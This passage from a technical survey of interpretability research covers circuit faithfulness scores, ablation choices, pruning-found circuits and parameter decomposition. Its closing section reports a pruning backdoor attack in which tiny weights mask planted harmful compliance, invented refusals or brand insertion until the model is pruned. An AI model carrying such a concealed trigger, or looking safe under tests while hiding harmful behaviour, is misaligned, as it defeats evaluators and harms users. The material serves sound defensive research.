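Makelov and colleagues, who devised the example, called this an illusion. Wu and colleagues reject the label, partly because Makelov and colleagues' test for illusions also flags the third unit, which does carry the signal. They regard such results as facts about the geometry of the network's activations. But no input to this network produces (3, 2, 1), so the experiment shows what the network would do in that state, not how it normally computes its output.

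### Keeping a part and removing it

Removing a part from an otherwise intact network tests whether the part is necessary. Keeping only that part, and replacing everything else, tests whether it is sufficient. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) turns these into two scores for a circuit. If m is a measure of performance, such as the average margin, the faithfulness of a circuit C is

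(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m(C) is the performance with everything outside the circuit replaced, m(M) is that of the full model, and m(∅) is that of the model with every part replaced. Completeness uses the same scale, but replaces the circuit and keeps the rest. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

A circuit can pass the faithfulness test and fail the completeness test. If a network computes min(1, a + b), as in the earlier example of redundancy, a circuit containing only a has a faithfulness of 1. But removing a leaves b, which also produces the full output, so completeness is 1 instead of 0. A researcher who ran only the faithfulness test would discard b and miss the redundancy.

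The faithfulness test also has to remove everything the diagram leaves out. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, for example by predicting D after A B C D … A B C. The researchers scored each circuit twice, once with only the selected connections kept and once with every outgoing connection kept for any node that had at least one selected connection. The looser method raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Most of the accuracy of a circuit scored that way can therefore come from connections missing from the diagram.

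Repeated searches also selected different connections, even on the same kind of input. In the models with more than 70 million parameters, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable subgraphs. If so, a connection's absence from one circuit is weak evidence that the full network doesn't use it.

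### Compensation by later layers

Suppose an early head adds 3 to the margin, and a later head adds

0.8 × ReLU(3 − s)

where s is the margin so far. In the intact network s is 3, so the later head adds nothing. If we remove the early head, s is 0 and the later head adds 2.4. The margin falls by only 0.6, which makes the early head look five times less important than it is. Removing the later head alone changes nothing, but removing both heads costs the full 3.

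We could uncover this by removing the early head while holding the later head at its original output of zero. The margin would then fall by 3. Normalisation can hide a loss in a similar way. If an ablation halves every number in the residual stream, RMSNorm cancels the change by rescaling them.

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes a natural case of compensation in GPT-2 small. On the indirect object task, attention heads called name movers attend to a name earlier in the sentence and raise its score. When researchers ablate them, other heads, called backup name movers, perform a similar function. Bayat Makou and colleagues likewise suggest that many connections can each be removed alone without stopping the computation, because it can take redundant or compensatory routes.

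A small effect from removing a part on its own is therefore poor evidence that the part is idle. It is also unclear whether an explanation should include a backup like the later head in the example, which contributes nothing on ordinary prompts but would matter on an unusual input that disrupted the early head.

### The 2024 study of faithfulness scores

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined how such choices affected published circuits. They listed six:

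- how finely to divide the network
- whether to replace nodes, edges or whole paths
- what value to substitute
- whether to treat token positions separately
- whether to destroy the signal in a normal run or restore it in a corrupted one
- whether to alter the circuit or everything outside it

Seven earlier studies had used seven different combinations.

The main case was a hand-made circuit for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. Its discoverers had mean-ablated nodes at specific token positions and reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's gap between the scores of the correct and incorrect names. The circuit was defined as a set of edges, but ablating edges instead of nodes gave much higher recovery, with a median well above 100%. Recovery was lower with resampling than with mean ablation, and lower when ablation covered every token position instead of specific ones.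 Some combinations gave recovery below 0%, which means that the circuit gave the incorrect name a higher score than the correct one.

The order of averaging also affected the score. The original study averaged the gaps over all prompts and then calculated a percentage. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave substantially higher scores. Scores varied widely between prompts, and the circuit matched the model on average but not on many single prompts. A few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's gap is close to zero. If its gap is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the score is 20,000%.

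Miller and colleagues then studied a tiny transformer that a program had compiled from a known algorithm, so they knew how it worked. At each position, it outputs the proportion of earlier characters that are an x. One connection carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. This connection seems unnecessary under resampling, which leaves the information intact, but essential under zero ablation, which destroys it. Three automated search methods had looked imperfect when judged against the circuit that zero ablation requires. After Miller and colleagues adapted two of them to work on edges, all three perfectly recovered the circuit that resampling requires.

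They conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until someone specifies how to ablate the rest of the network. Whether a discarded set of weights is negligible also depends on how it is ablated. A set that seems negligible under mean ablation may still supply constants that the network needs, so a full explanation has to include those constants even if it leaves out the weights that produce them.

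### Benchmarks since then

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark with fixed tasks, models and counterfactual prompts. It measures faithfulness at many circuit sizes and uses separate scores for two goals that earlier work had often mixed. The area under the faithfulness curve is larger for circuits that do the task well. The area between the curve and 1 measures how far the circuits are from the full model, so zero is best.

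On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, one fast search method had a distance of 0.03 with counterfactual ablation, 0.29 with mean ablation and 0.30 with optimised constants. Random circuits had a distance of 0.75. The benchmark also uses counterfactual ablation to score the circuits, and Mueller and colleagues say they expected this match to help, so the results don't show that counterfactual ablation is more accurate in general.

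Measuring each connection's effect exactly did not always produce the best circuits. On the same task in a small Qwen model, a search that replaced connections one at a time had a distance of 0.49, while a gradient approximation reached 0.02 (lower is better). Mueller and colleagues suggest that the exact search did worse because it was so slow that they gave it fewer examples, and because the effects of removing single connections may not predict the effect of removing many together.

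A later competition on the benchmark improved some of the scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one successful entry filtered out connections whose estimated effect was positive on some samples of the data and negative on others. This can bring the circuits closer to the full model on average, but the removed connections do affect the output, and may do so strongly on particular prompts. Another entry reached 2.43 on the area under the curve for GPT-2 small, so its circuits favored the correct answer more than twice as strongly as the full model did. That is possible only if the circuits leave out parts that normally work against the correct answer.

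Zhang and colleagues tested whether circuits also reproduce a model's mistakes. They scored a 26-head version of the hand-made circuit separately on prompts GPT-2 small answers correctly and prompts it gets wrong.

| Replacement | Faithfulness | Same answer when the model is right | Same answer when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Resample | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
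| Optimised constant | 0.906 | About 100% | 10.0% |

The replacement with the lowest faithfulness score reproduced the most errors. With the other two, the circuit usually gave the correct name where the full model had given the wrong one. Three automated methods had the same problem under mean ablation, even though they were designed to match the model's output distribution rather than the correct answers.

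Zhang and colleagues then searched for omitted heads that would reproduce the model's errors when restored. Restoring 63 combinations of head and token position raised agreement with the model on its errors from 14.2% to 75.1% on new prompts, while agreement on correct answers fell by 0.41 points. Random additions of the same size had a smaller effect. The discarded heads therefore contained much of what determines the model's wrong answers. This did not show up in the average score because the model made only 225 errors on the 26,000 test prompts.

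Part of such a gap can arise because a model's errors tend to have small margins, so any disturbance can flip the answer. When the researchers compared correct and incorrect answers with similar margins, several gaps on science questions shrank. In one case the circuit reproduced 54.9% of errors and 46.7% of the matched correct answers. But on the indirect object task, the gap persisted in every configuration.

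### Errors that cancel

A search for a small circuit can also select removals whose errors cancel out. Suppose six parts contribute 5, 4, 1, −2, −3 and −3 to the margin, for a total of 2. Keeping only the 5 and one −3 also gives 2, and so does keeping only the 4 and the −2. Each pair is a perfectly faithful circuit by the usual test, but the two pairs share no parts, and each leaves out individual contributions larger than the whole margin.

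This coincidence occurred without choosing prompts to produce it. On a varied set of prompts, the removed contributions would have to cancel on every one, which is harder to achieve. But the number of possible subsets doubles with each added part, so a search over thousands of parts has many chances to find such a cancellation on a narrow task, and this is one way a pruned circuit can be small and accurate but still wrong.

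The usual test misses the problem because it removes everything outside the circuit at once. Removing only the part that contributes 4, and leaving the other five in place, changes the margin from 2 to −2.

### Removing random and worst-case subsets

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, build this stricter test into a method called parameter decomposition. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each the product of one column and one row of numbers. A second network estimates how important each piece is at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies each piece by

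g + (1 − g)r

where g is its importance and r is any number between 0 and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always stays whole. A piece with an importance of 0 can disappear, stay, or shrink by any amount. Training adjusts the pieces and the importance estimates so that the output stays about the same whatever the values of r, while marking as few pieces as possible as important.

The method can't try every combination, so it draws some values of r at random and finds others with an adversarial search, which uses gradient ascent to look for the values that change the output most. Random sampling alone can greatly underestimate the worst case. Decompositions that Bushnaq and colleagues trained without the adversarial search failed badly when tested with it.

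Under the strict rule, two pieces that cancel each other both count as important, even if removing them together changes nothing. The rule also excludes a kind of fake explanation that has a separate component for every training input, with weights chosen to give the right output on that input alone. This lookup table matches the model perfectly when only the "important" component is present, but the match fails when components for other inputs are partly switched on, because they interfere.

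Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 pieces were in use, of which an average of 205 mattered at each token. The full model's loss was 2.71 nats. Shrinking the other pieces by random amounts raised it to 2.84, and removing every piece with an importance of zero raised it to 2.94. Both tests also left out a small remainder that the pieces don't capture. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so the pieces marked unimportant still contribute noticeably as a group.

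The worst-case results were much weaker. The outputs differed from the original's by 0.83 nats after 20 steps of adversarial search, 3.84 after 80 steps, and 40.2 after 320. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces therefore control the output almost completely.

### How strong the adversary should be

Bushnaq and colleagues argue against requiring complete robustness, because an unrestricted adversary could break even a correct explanation. Inactive circuits, like features that share space, add a little noise to the computation. Suppose 10,000 inactive pieces each contribute 0.01 with a random sign. Their sum is typically about 1 in magnitude. If an adversary removes all the negative ones, the roughly 5,000 positive ones left add up to about 50. The output changes drastically, even though the network wasn't using any of these pieces to compute its answer.

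They solve this by making the adversary use the same value of r for a given piece on every prompt in a batch. The noise has different signs on different prompts, so values that make it add up on one prompt won't do so on the others. In the example, the best shared choice for 128 unrelated prompts would shift each by about 3.5 instead of 50. A real flaw in the explanation would still show up, because removing the same pieces would change the output on many prompts.

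The restriction fits how people use explanations. Someone who deletes the pieces that a model uses for biology is very unlikely to choose a set that matches the noise on an unrelated prompt. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest requiring robustness only to the ablations that someone might realistically perform, on the inputs they care about. They accept that inactive circuits contribute slightly to the output, and think a much shorter description is usually worth the loss of accuracy.

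However, noise on single prompts can't fully explain the worst-case results above, because those came from a test that already used the restriction on a batch of 128 sequences. Bushnaq and colleagues call the decomposition less robust than they would like and expect that better adversarial training could improve it. It is still unclear how much robustness is enough.

The restriction also makes the test less sensitive to rare behaviour. The search maximises the average change over the batch, so it tends to pick removals that affect many prompts over ones that greatly affect only one.

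## Circuits found by pruning: small, readable and sometimes wrong

Finding a circuit in an ordinary network means discarding a very large number of nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues trained networks in which almost every weight is exactly zero, so cutting out a circuit discards far fewer connections. Some of these circuits are small enough to read in full, but later work found that circuits cut out in this way can be inaccurate descriptions of the network they came from.

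### Zeros set during training and weights deleted afterwards

Gao and colleagues start with dense networks and gradually lower the number of weights that survive each update over the first half of training. A zeroed weight can return if an update makes it large enough. Suppose a matrix of four weights can keep only two, and the weights are 0.5, 0.012, 0 and 0. If the next update moves them to 0.498, 0.009, 0.011 and 0.002, the third weight replaces the second. Training therefore sets the connections and their values together, and the surviving weights can adapt to the zeros during the rest of training.

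Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and they don't expect the method to produce frontier models.

Deleting small weights from a finished network takes much less compute, but that network learned to compute with those weights present. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) tested whether deletion also produces simpler circuits. Zhang pruned an image classifier, retrained it to recover accuracy, and then extracted a circuit for each of 100 classes, such as "American alligator". Each circuit had to reproduce the model's own decisions about whether an image belonged to that class.

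After Wanda removed 70% or 90% of the weights, the circuits contained about a third or a ninth as many weights as those in the original model, but only because pruning had removed weights everywhere. The circuits had slightly more nodes, which are what a person has to interpret. They took up 15.0% of the nodes in the original model and 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more in the pruned ones. Zhang hypothesises that training can organise a computation around sparsity, whereas pruning removes weights from a computation that is already organised. Nobody has yet tested this by training the same classifier with sparse weights from scratch.

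A third option is to rewrite a finished model's weight matrices using sparse factors. According to Zhang, *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) finds smaller circuits this way in pretrained language models, possibly because the factors create new units, while pruning keeps the old ones.

Zhang also looked at what the deleted weights had been doing. This time the classifier lost 70% of its weights with no retraining, and its accuracy on American alligators fell from 92% to 48%. Restoring only the deleted weights in the original model's alligator circuit brought accuracy back to 92%. Over all 100 classes, restoring the weights in a class's own circuit reversed 93% of the drop in the correct class's log-probability caused by Wanda, and 81% of the drop caused by magnitude pruning. Restoring the same number of weights elsewhere reversed at most 42%.

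A stricter comparison matched the restored weights on layer and Wanda score. Weights from a class's own circuit undid 94% of the damage, and weights from outside it undid 8%. Weights that the pruning method scored as equally unimportant therefore differed more than tenfold in how much they contributed to a given class.

### How Gao and colleagues cut out a circuit

To find the circuit for a task, Gao and colleagues leave the network's weights alone and give every node an adjustable number that switches it on or off. They then train these numbers to minimise

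task loss + c × (number of nodes kept)

where c is the price of keeping a node. An on-off switch has no useful slope, so they use the slope of a smooth curve in its place when they calculate updates. Afterwards, they look for the number of nodes that just reaches the target loss, and fit a scale and an offset to the final scores, because the cut-down networks are often badly calibrated. They say it is unclear whether this last step is principled. For each combination of model and task they run the search 256 times while tuning its settings.

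The researchers compared a sparse and a dense model with the same pretraining loss. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the network running severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

One circuit correctly predicted how the whole network would behave on inputs unlike the ones used to find it, which is better evidence than a low task loss. The circuit determines whether a list in Python code should close with one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. A high average means that the list is nested. If this account is right, a very long nested list should dilute the average and make the model close it with one bracket too few. The full model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

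Even this account leaves out parts that affected the network's predictions. The circuit has 6 channels, with 283 edges to the rest of the network. To make it that small, the researchers removed another 11 attention channels and 48 neurons that seemed redundant, with 1,217 more edges, and rescaled two of the remaining signals to compensate. In one case, a later attention layer amplified a signal from an earlier one, and zeroing the later layer's contribution raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.004 nats. The researchers called this contribution redundant because replacing it with a multiple of the earlier signal reduced the increase to 0.0007 nats.

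Gao and colleagues don't claim that their circuits are fully faithful. A stricter standard would require a circuit to keep working when a node outside it is set to any value the node takes on ordinary text, not only its average. In their early experiments, this standard was much harder to meet.

### A replication that checked the circuits against the full model

Jacob Drori replicated this work in early 2026, using models trained on simple stories. He tested three tasks: choosing a pronoun to match a name ("when Rita ran, she"), a simplified version of the indirect object task, and choosing between a full stop and a question mark. The main result mostly held up. Sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on the first two tasks, but on the third only two of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable, but Drori found several problems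 when he compared them with the full models.

The first problem was that pruning could find a circuit for a task that makes no sense. Drori changed the correct answers in the pronoun task, so that a male name should be followed by "is" and a female name by "when". About 30 nodes were enough to get more than 95% of these right. The real task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss, which is somewhat reassuring, but the search can evidently assemble a behaviour from parts that the model uses for something else. Since the model already distinguishes male from female names, the search only had to connect that information to two unrelated words. It also had many possible circuits to choose from, since a network with 10,000 nodes, for example, has about 10⁸⁷ different sets of 30.

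A second circuit did the real pronoun task but left out an important step. In the full model, an attention head attends from the last word to the name. The circuit kept this head but none of the nodes that determine where it attends, so it attended equally to every word. It still worked because the search had kept only value nodes that respond strongly to names and hardly at all to anything else, so averaging over the whole sentence passed on the name. A reader of the circuit wouldn't know that the full model relied on the head's attention pattern.

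This circuit would probably also pass the reverse experiment. The value nodes carry the name in both versions, so removing them should break the task even if the circuit describes the attention incorrectly.

Some nodes also changed roles. One was negative for female names in the pruned model but positive for male names in the full model. This change could be fairly harmless. Suppose the node adds 1 for any name and subtracts 1 for a female name, so its value is 1 for male names and 0 for female names. If pruning removes the first input, the values become 0 and −1, and the difference between them stays the same. A change in the circuit for question marks is harder to dismiss. One node in that circuit separated questions from other sentences, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence did not predict whether the sentence was a question.

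### One hundred searches for the same circuit

Drori's clearest test used the simplified indirect object task, with sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Rita urged him". The pronoun has to match the first name. In all the prompts used for pruning, the two names had opposite genders, so two rules gave the right answer:

- match the gender of the first name
- choose the opposite of the second name's gender

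The rules disagree when both names have the same gender. For "when Leo was at the store, Samuel urged", the first rule gives "him" and the second gives "her". The full model was right on 89% of opposite-gender prompts and 81% of same-gender prompts, so it can't have relied on the second rule.

Drori ran the pruning search 100 times with different random starting points and orders of the data. In 77 runs, the circuit reached the target loss of 0.15. On same-gender prompts, many of these 77 circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability close to zero, as the second rule would. In those runs, the search had kept a rule that the full model doesn't follow and removed the one it does. The score on the pruning prompts didn't distinguish these circuits from the better ones.

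Drori concludes that the pruning method is at fault, and that the results provide little evidence about whether weight-sparse training is promising. It is not yet known whether sparse models would still have much smaller circuits if the search had to find faithful ones. The results also don't apply directly to Gao and colleagues' published circuits, because Drori set removed nodes to zero instead of to their average. Using zero usually gave smaller circuits, but Drori later thought that averages might have given more faithful ones.

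### How normalisation can amplify what is left

Part of the problem may come from the normalisation step just before the final scores. Pruning removes many contributions to the residual stream, so the stream shrinks, and this step then divides it by a smaller number, which amplifies whatever remains.

Suppose that 20 nodes in the full model each add 1 in the direction that favours the correct word, and the stream's overall size is 10. After normalisation, the signal is 20/10 = 2. If a circuit keeps only two of these nodes and pruning reduces the stream's overall size to 1, the signal is still 2/1 = 2. The circuit gives the same answer with the same confidence, so the 18 missing nodes look unnecessary even though they supplied 90% of the signal in the full model.

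Drori confirmed that the stream was smaller in pruned models and then tried to prevent the amplification. For each batch of text, Drori ran the full model first, saved the divisors from its normalisation steps, and reused them in the pruned model. In the example, the circuit's signal would then be 2/10 = 0.2, and the search would have to keep more nodes.

With these numbers frozen, the circuits needed to reach a given loss were much larger. On same-gender prompts, they generalised better than before in the larger model, which had 3,072 residual stream channels. They generalised worse in a smaller model with 1,024 channels, which surprised Drori. One possible reason is that Drori tuned the search once for each model and task and used the same settings for all 100 runs, so a lucky or unlucky choice would affect every run. Freezing seems right in principle because it removes an advantage that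 the full network never had, but it doesn't guarantee a faithful circuit.

Zhang used a similar safeguard in the image classifier, where each normalisation step had to divide by a number at least as large as in the full model. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between the unpruned classifier and its circuits was 0.78 with the safeguard and 0.63 without it. For the classifiers with 90% of their weights pruned, removing the safeguard lowered agreement by only 0.03 or 0.04. Comparing circuits without the safeguard would therefore have made the pruned models look simpler than they were.

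Gao and colleagues fit a scale to the final scores, which can have the same effect as normalisation. If a circuit's margin is 0.2 and the full model's is 2, multiplying the circuit's scores by 10 hides the difference. Freezing the normalisation wouldn't prevent this.

### Explaining single weights

A circuit explains a set of weights in terms of one task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, instead tried to explain single weights across all of a model's training text. They set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. They then asked a language model to write a short program that picks out those places.

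Two measurements test the rule. Recovery is the share of the damage that disappears if the weight is restored only where the rule applies. Inverse is the share that disappears if the weight is restored everywhere else. A good rule has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0, and its score is

min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

For example, removing one weight from a sparse model of Python code raised the loss by 0.00042 nats, and the proposed rule was that the weight matters when the current word is "import" or "from". Restoring the weight only on those words undid the whole increase, and restoring it only on other words undid none of it, so the rule scored 1. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim count a weight as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of the text.

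The tested weights came from the feed-forward layers of four models. The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights that passed on the text used to write the rule, on new text, and under a stricter test that required a reliably high average over ten new samples.

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
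| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The conference abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports rates on new text of 17% to 35% for sparse models and 5% to 9% for dense ones. Rates are lower under the stricter test, but the gap between sparse and dense models is proportionally much wider. The percentages differed by up to about 30 points depending on which language model wrote the rules, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

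Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that the zeros in a sparse model are trivially interpretable, so the great majority of its parameters have an explanation. This is true but not very informative, because in a model with 99% of its weights at zero, at least 99% of the parameters would count as explained even if nobody understood any of the nonzero weights. The 85% of nonzero weights in the best model that did not pass the strict test is a more useful figure.

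Weights with small effects were also harder to explain. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights that changed the loss by at least 0.0001 nats passed the strict test, and the pass rate was lower among weights with less effect. One neuron in Drori's sparse model has 86 nonzero inputs and responds to verbs of speech such as "whispered". The researchers analysed 20 of these inputs, because the individual effects of the other 66 were too small to measure. Those 66 could still matter together, as with the aligned weights described earlier.

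Some failures come from limits on the kind of rule allowed. One weight in a circuit for closing strings scored −0.98 when the rule could use only the current word, and 0.83 when it could also use the previous eight. A weight that responds to a more abstract condition, such as whether a passage is about a person, might count as uninterpretable only because a short program can't express that condition. Even a perfect rule would describe only when a weight matters and would leave out what it computes.

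### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

The rules for single weights held up on new text, but that text was of the same kind as the original. Earlier work had shown that a simplified model can match the original model on familiar inputs and diverge from it on others. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers to close brackets of 20 types, nested up to 10 deep. These transformers were almost perfect on bracket arrangements they had never seen, and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting.

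The researchers then simplified the numbers that determine where the second layer attends by keeping only their few strongest directions. With four directions, the simplified model almost always made the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements, but it often failed on new arrangements where the original succeeded. With eight directions, it still did badly on some sequences nested 11 or 12 deep that the original could handle.

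A different simplification erred the other way. Friedman and colleagues made the layer attend only to its highest-scoring position, which is how a person might summarise what the layer does. This version matched the original on new arrangements but was slightly more accurate on deeper nesting, so someone relying on it would have overestimated the original's accuracy there.

Friedman and colleagues found similar results for somewhat larger models trained on Java code and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gap was largest when the model had to repeat a word from earlier in the program. Simplifying a single attention head reduced agreement with the original model on such words to 75% in Java, and to as little as 61% in the other languages. There was no clear gap on more deeply nested Java, perhaps because other clues in real code also help predict the right bracket.

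One explanation Friedman and colleagues suggest is that a feature can account for little of the variation in a model's activations and still be important for generalisation, for instance because it is rare in the training data. A method that keeps whatever is strongest on familiar text would then remove a feature the model needs on unfamiliar text. The experiments removed weak directions rather than small weights, and simplified only one part of a model at a time, so they support this idea but don't establish that it holds for pruning small weights.

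A simplified model can also be wrong because it adds something. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained a sparse replacement for a layer that takes the absolute value of each input number separately. In one experiment, about 5% of the training examples were the same input, with the first three numbers equal to 1 and the rest 0. The replacement learned a special feature for that example, because one active feature is sparser than three. It gave the right output for the example but computed it the wrong way. If we change the first number slightly, the original layer changes only its first output, while the special feature changes all three.

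In a toy model, Olah found that the special feature disappeared when the replacement was trained to respond to small changes in the same way as the original. The result is preliminary, and Olah doesn't expect an exact match to be desirable in real networks, where features that share space blur these responses.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) also notes that a circuit and a model may agree on one input while computing very different functions. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests for this by finding circuits on one variant of a task and scoring them on others. Some circuits did badly even on the variant used to find them. With one fast search method, 17 of 59 scores on that variant were below 0.3, where 1 means as good as the full model, and four were no better than the score of a model with every part ablated. A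 more careful version of the method had no scores that low, and its median was 0.90.

### What a good score says about the discarded set

A good score shows that the kept nodes can do the task when every other node has a particular replacement value. It bounds only the average effect of replacing all the discarded nodes together, on prompts like those tested. It doesn't show that the full network does the task without using the discarded nodes.

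*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines an extreme form of the redundancy described earlier, in which two circuits each perform nearly as well as the full model but share few or no edges. Each circuit then consists almost entirely of edges that the other leaves out.

The discarded set may also do things that the task doesn't require. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained sparse and dense transformers to choose the next step in simple logical proofs. Some proofs needed one rule, such as combining p and q into "p and q", and others needed several. The circuits for the longer proofs included nodes absent from the circuits for the individual rules. In a sparse model, removing them reduced accuracy on proofs with several rules but had little effect on proofs with one, so they would have seemed negligible if only single rules had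 been tested.

Choosing the circuit with the best score doesn't guarantee the best performance on new prompts either. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits from the same search method. They scored each circuit by how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's, then measured how often it gave the full model's answer (or, for one task, the correct answer) on new prompts. On four tasks in pretrained language models, the circuit with the better score did worse on the new prompts in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method.

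Most of these mistakes were minor, since the higher-ranked circuit was typically only one or two percentage points worse. The check is also imperfect, because it too replaced everything outside the circuit, using activations from other prompts. The mistakes could be much larger when the score came from setting the discarded parts to zero, as Drori did. When the researchers randomly altered circuits for a task about comparing years, that score ranked the worse circuit higher in 53.4% of pairs, and those circuits were worse by an average of 25.5 points.

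Geng and colleagues then took 100 pairs that the score had ranked wrongly and restored the full model's signals on some of the excluded connections. In 96 pairs, restoring some set of connections reversed the ranking. They tried up to 50 sets for each pair, so a few reversals may be due to chance, although each also had to hold on new prompts. In 60 pairs, it was enough to restore about 5% of the groups of excluded connections, typically 17 connections. The kept nodes had depended on signals from outside the circuit, and the score had partly measured how well they worked without those signals.

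As a more direct check, Drori removed nodes from the full model one at a time to see whether the 20 most important ones were in the circuit. Every circuit Drori looked at did poorly on this check. Many of the missing nodes were active on most inputs and had no obvious meaning. Drori suspects that they mainly keep the network's activations in their usual range, much as a constant would. If so, a sentence could reasonably summarise them in an explanation, but they are not negligible, because the full model performs worse without them.

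## Planted behaviours: tests in which someone put the behaviour there

In an ordinary network, nobody knows in advance which weights produce a given behaviour, so it is hard to tell whether a method has discarded something important. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a behaviour in weights they choose.

### A correction in the low-scoring weights

The clearest case is the pruning attack described earlier, in which a few small weights, among the lowest-scoring, carry a correction that masks harmful behaviour in the high-scoring ones.

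Egashira and colleagues attacked five language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and planted three behaviours, one at a time. In the first, the model answers dangerous requests that it would normally refuse. In the second, it refuses harmless requests and invents a reason. In the third, it inserts the name "McDonald's" into its answers. The correction occupied 5% of the weights for the first two behaviours and 1% for the third. The researchers then pruned the models with three methods: magnitude pruning, Wanda and SparseGPT. They left out magnitude pruning at 50% sparsity because it badly damages even unattacked models.

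The table shows, for three of the models, the percentage of 300 dangerous requests that each answered harmfully, as judged by another language model. The figures in brackets are for the original models, pruned in the same way.

| Model | Not pruned | Wanda, 50% | SparseGPT, 50% | Magnitude, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.3 (7.7) | 93.0 (22.0) | 86.7 (17.3) | 95.7 (8.0) |
| Llama3.1-8B | 2.0 (7.3) | 92.3 (16.3) | 36.0 (14.3) | 92.3 (9.0) |
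| OLMo-2-7B | 3.0 (3.0) | 80.7 (3.7) | 89.3 (5.0) | 94.3 (2.7) |

Heavy pruning made even the original Qwen and Llama models somewhat more likely to give harmful answers, so the attacked models need to be compared with them. But light magnitude pruning hardly affected the original Qwen model, so almost all of the rise from 9.3% to 95.7% must come from the attack.

The other two behaviours appeared in the same way. After 50% Wanda pruning, one version of the Llama model refused 97.3% of harmless requests, up from 0.5% before pruning, and another mentioned McDonald's in 98.8% of its answers, up from 0.1%.

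Ordinary tests of the unpruned models would have raised little suspicion. For the three models in the table, average scores on five standard benchmarks stayed within about three points of the originals. Some attacked models looked safer than the originals before pruning. The original Mistral-7B answered 43.7% of the dangerous requests. The attacked version answered 6.7% before pruning and 93.7% after 20% magnitude pruning.

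Egashira and colleagues chose the correcting weights by their Wanda scores, and a weight can have a low Wanda score because its input is small. But nearly all of these weights were also small in magnitude. Magnitude pruning at 20% sparsity, which deletes the smallest fifth of the weights in each layer, removed between 95.5% and 99.9% of the correcting weights, depending on the model.

The attack was less reliable against SparseGPT. The Llama model gave harmful answers to only 36.0% of the dangerous requests after 50% pruning, and under one SparseGPT setting the McDonald's version used the name in just 4.7% of its answers. A likely reason for the 36.0% is that SparseGPT partly rebuilds the correction when it adjusts the remaining weights, since the adjustments are designed to preserve each layer's outputs. Correcting weights that survived pruning can't be the main reason, because SparseGPT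 had removed 99.8% of them.

### Restoring the correcting weights

Pruning half of a model removes many weights besides the correcting ones. To check which removed weights mattered, Egashira and colleagues pruned the models to 50% and then put back the 5% of weights that carried the correction, leaving 45% at zero. A real user wouldn't know which weights the attacker had used, so the researchers also tested putting back the 5% with the lowest scores in the attacked model. The table again shows the percentage of harmful answers.

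| Model and pruning method | Pruned | Correcting weights restored | User's best guess restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B, Wanda | 92.3 | 1.3 | 35.7 |
| Llama3.1-8B, SparseGPT | 36.0 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B, Wanda | 80.7 | 5.0 | 71.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B, SparseGPT | 89.3 | 2.7 | 54.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Wanda | 93.0 | 14.0 | 75.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SparseGPT | 86.7 | 3.7 | 34.0 |

This is strong causal evidence, because restoring one weight in twenty removed most or all of the harmful behaviour even though nearly half of the model was still missing.

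Restoring a weight brings back both its original value and the correction, so the original values could in principle have been responsible. This is unlikely, because pruning the unattacked Llama model with Wanda removed weights with similarly low scores but raised the rate of harmful answers only to 16.3%.

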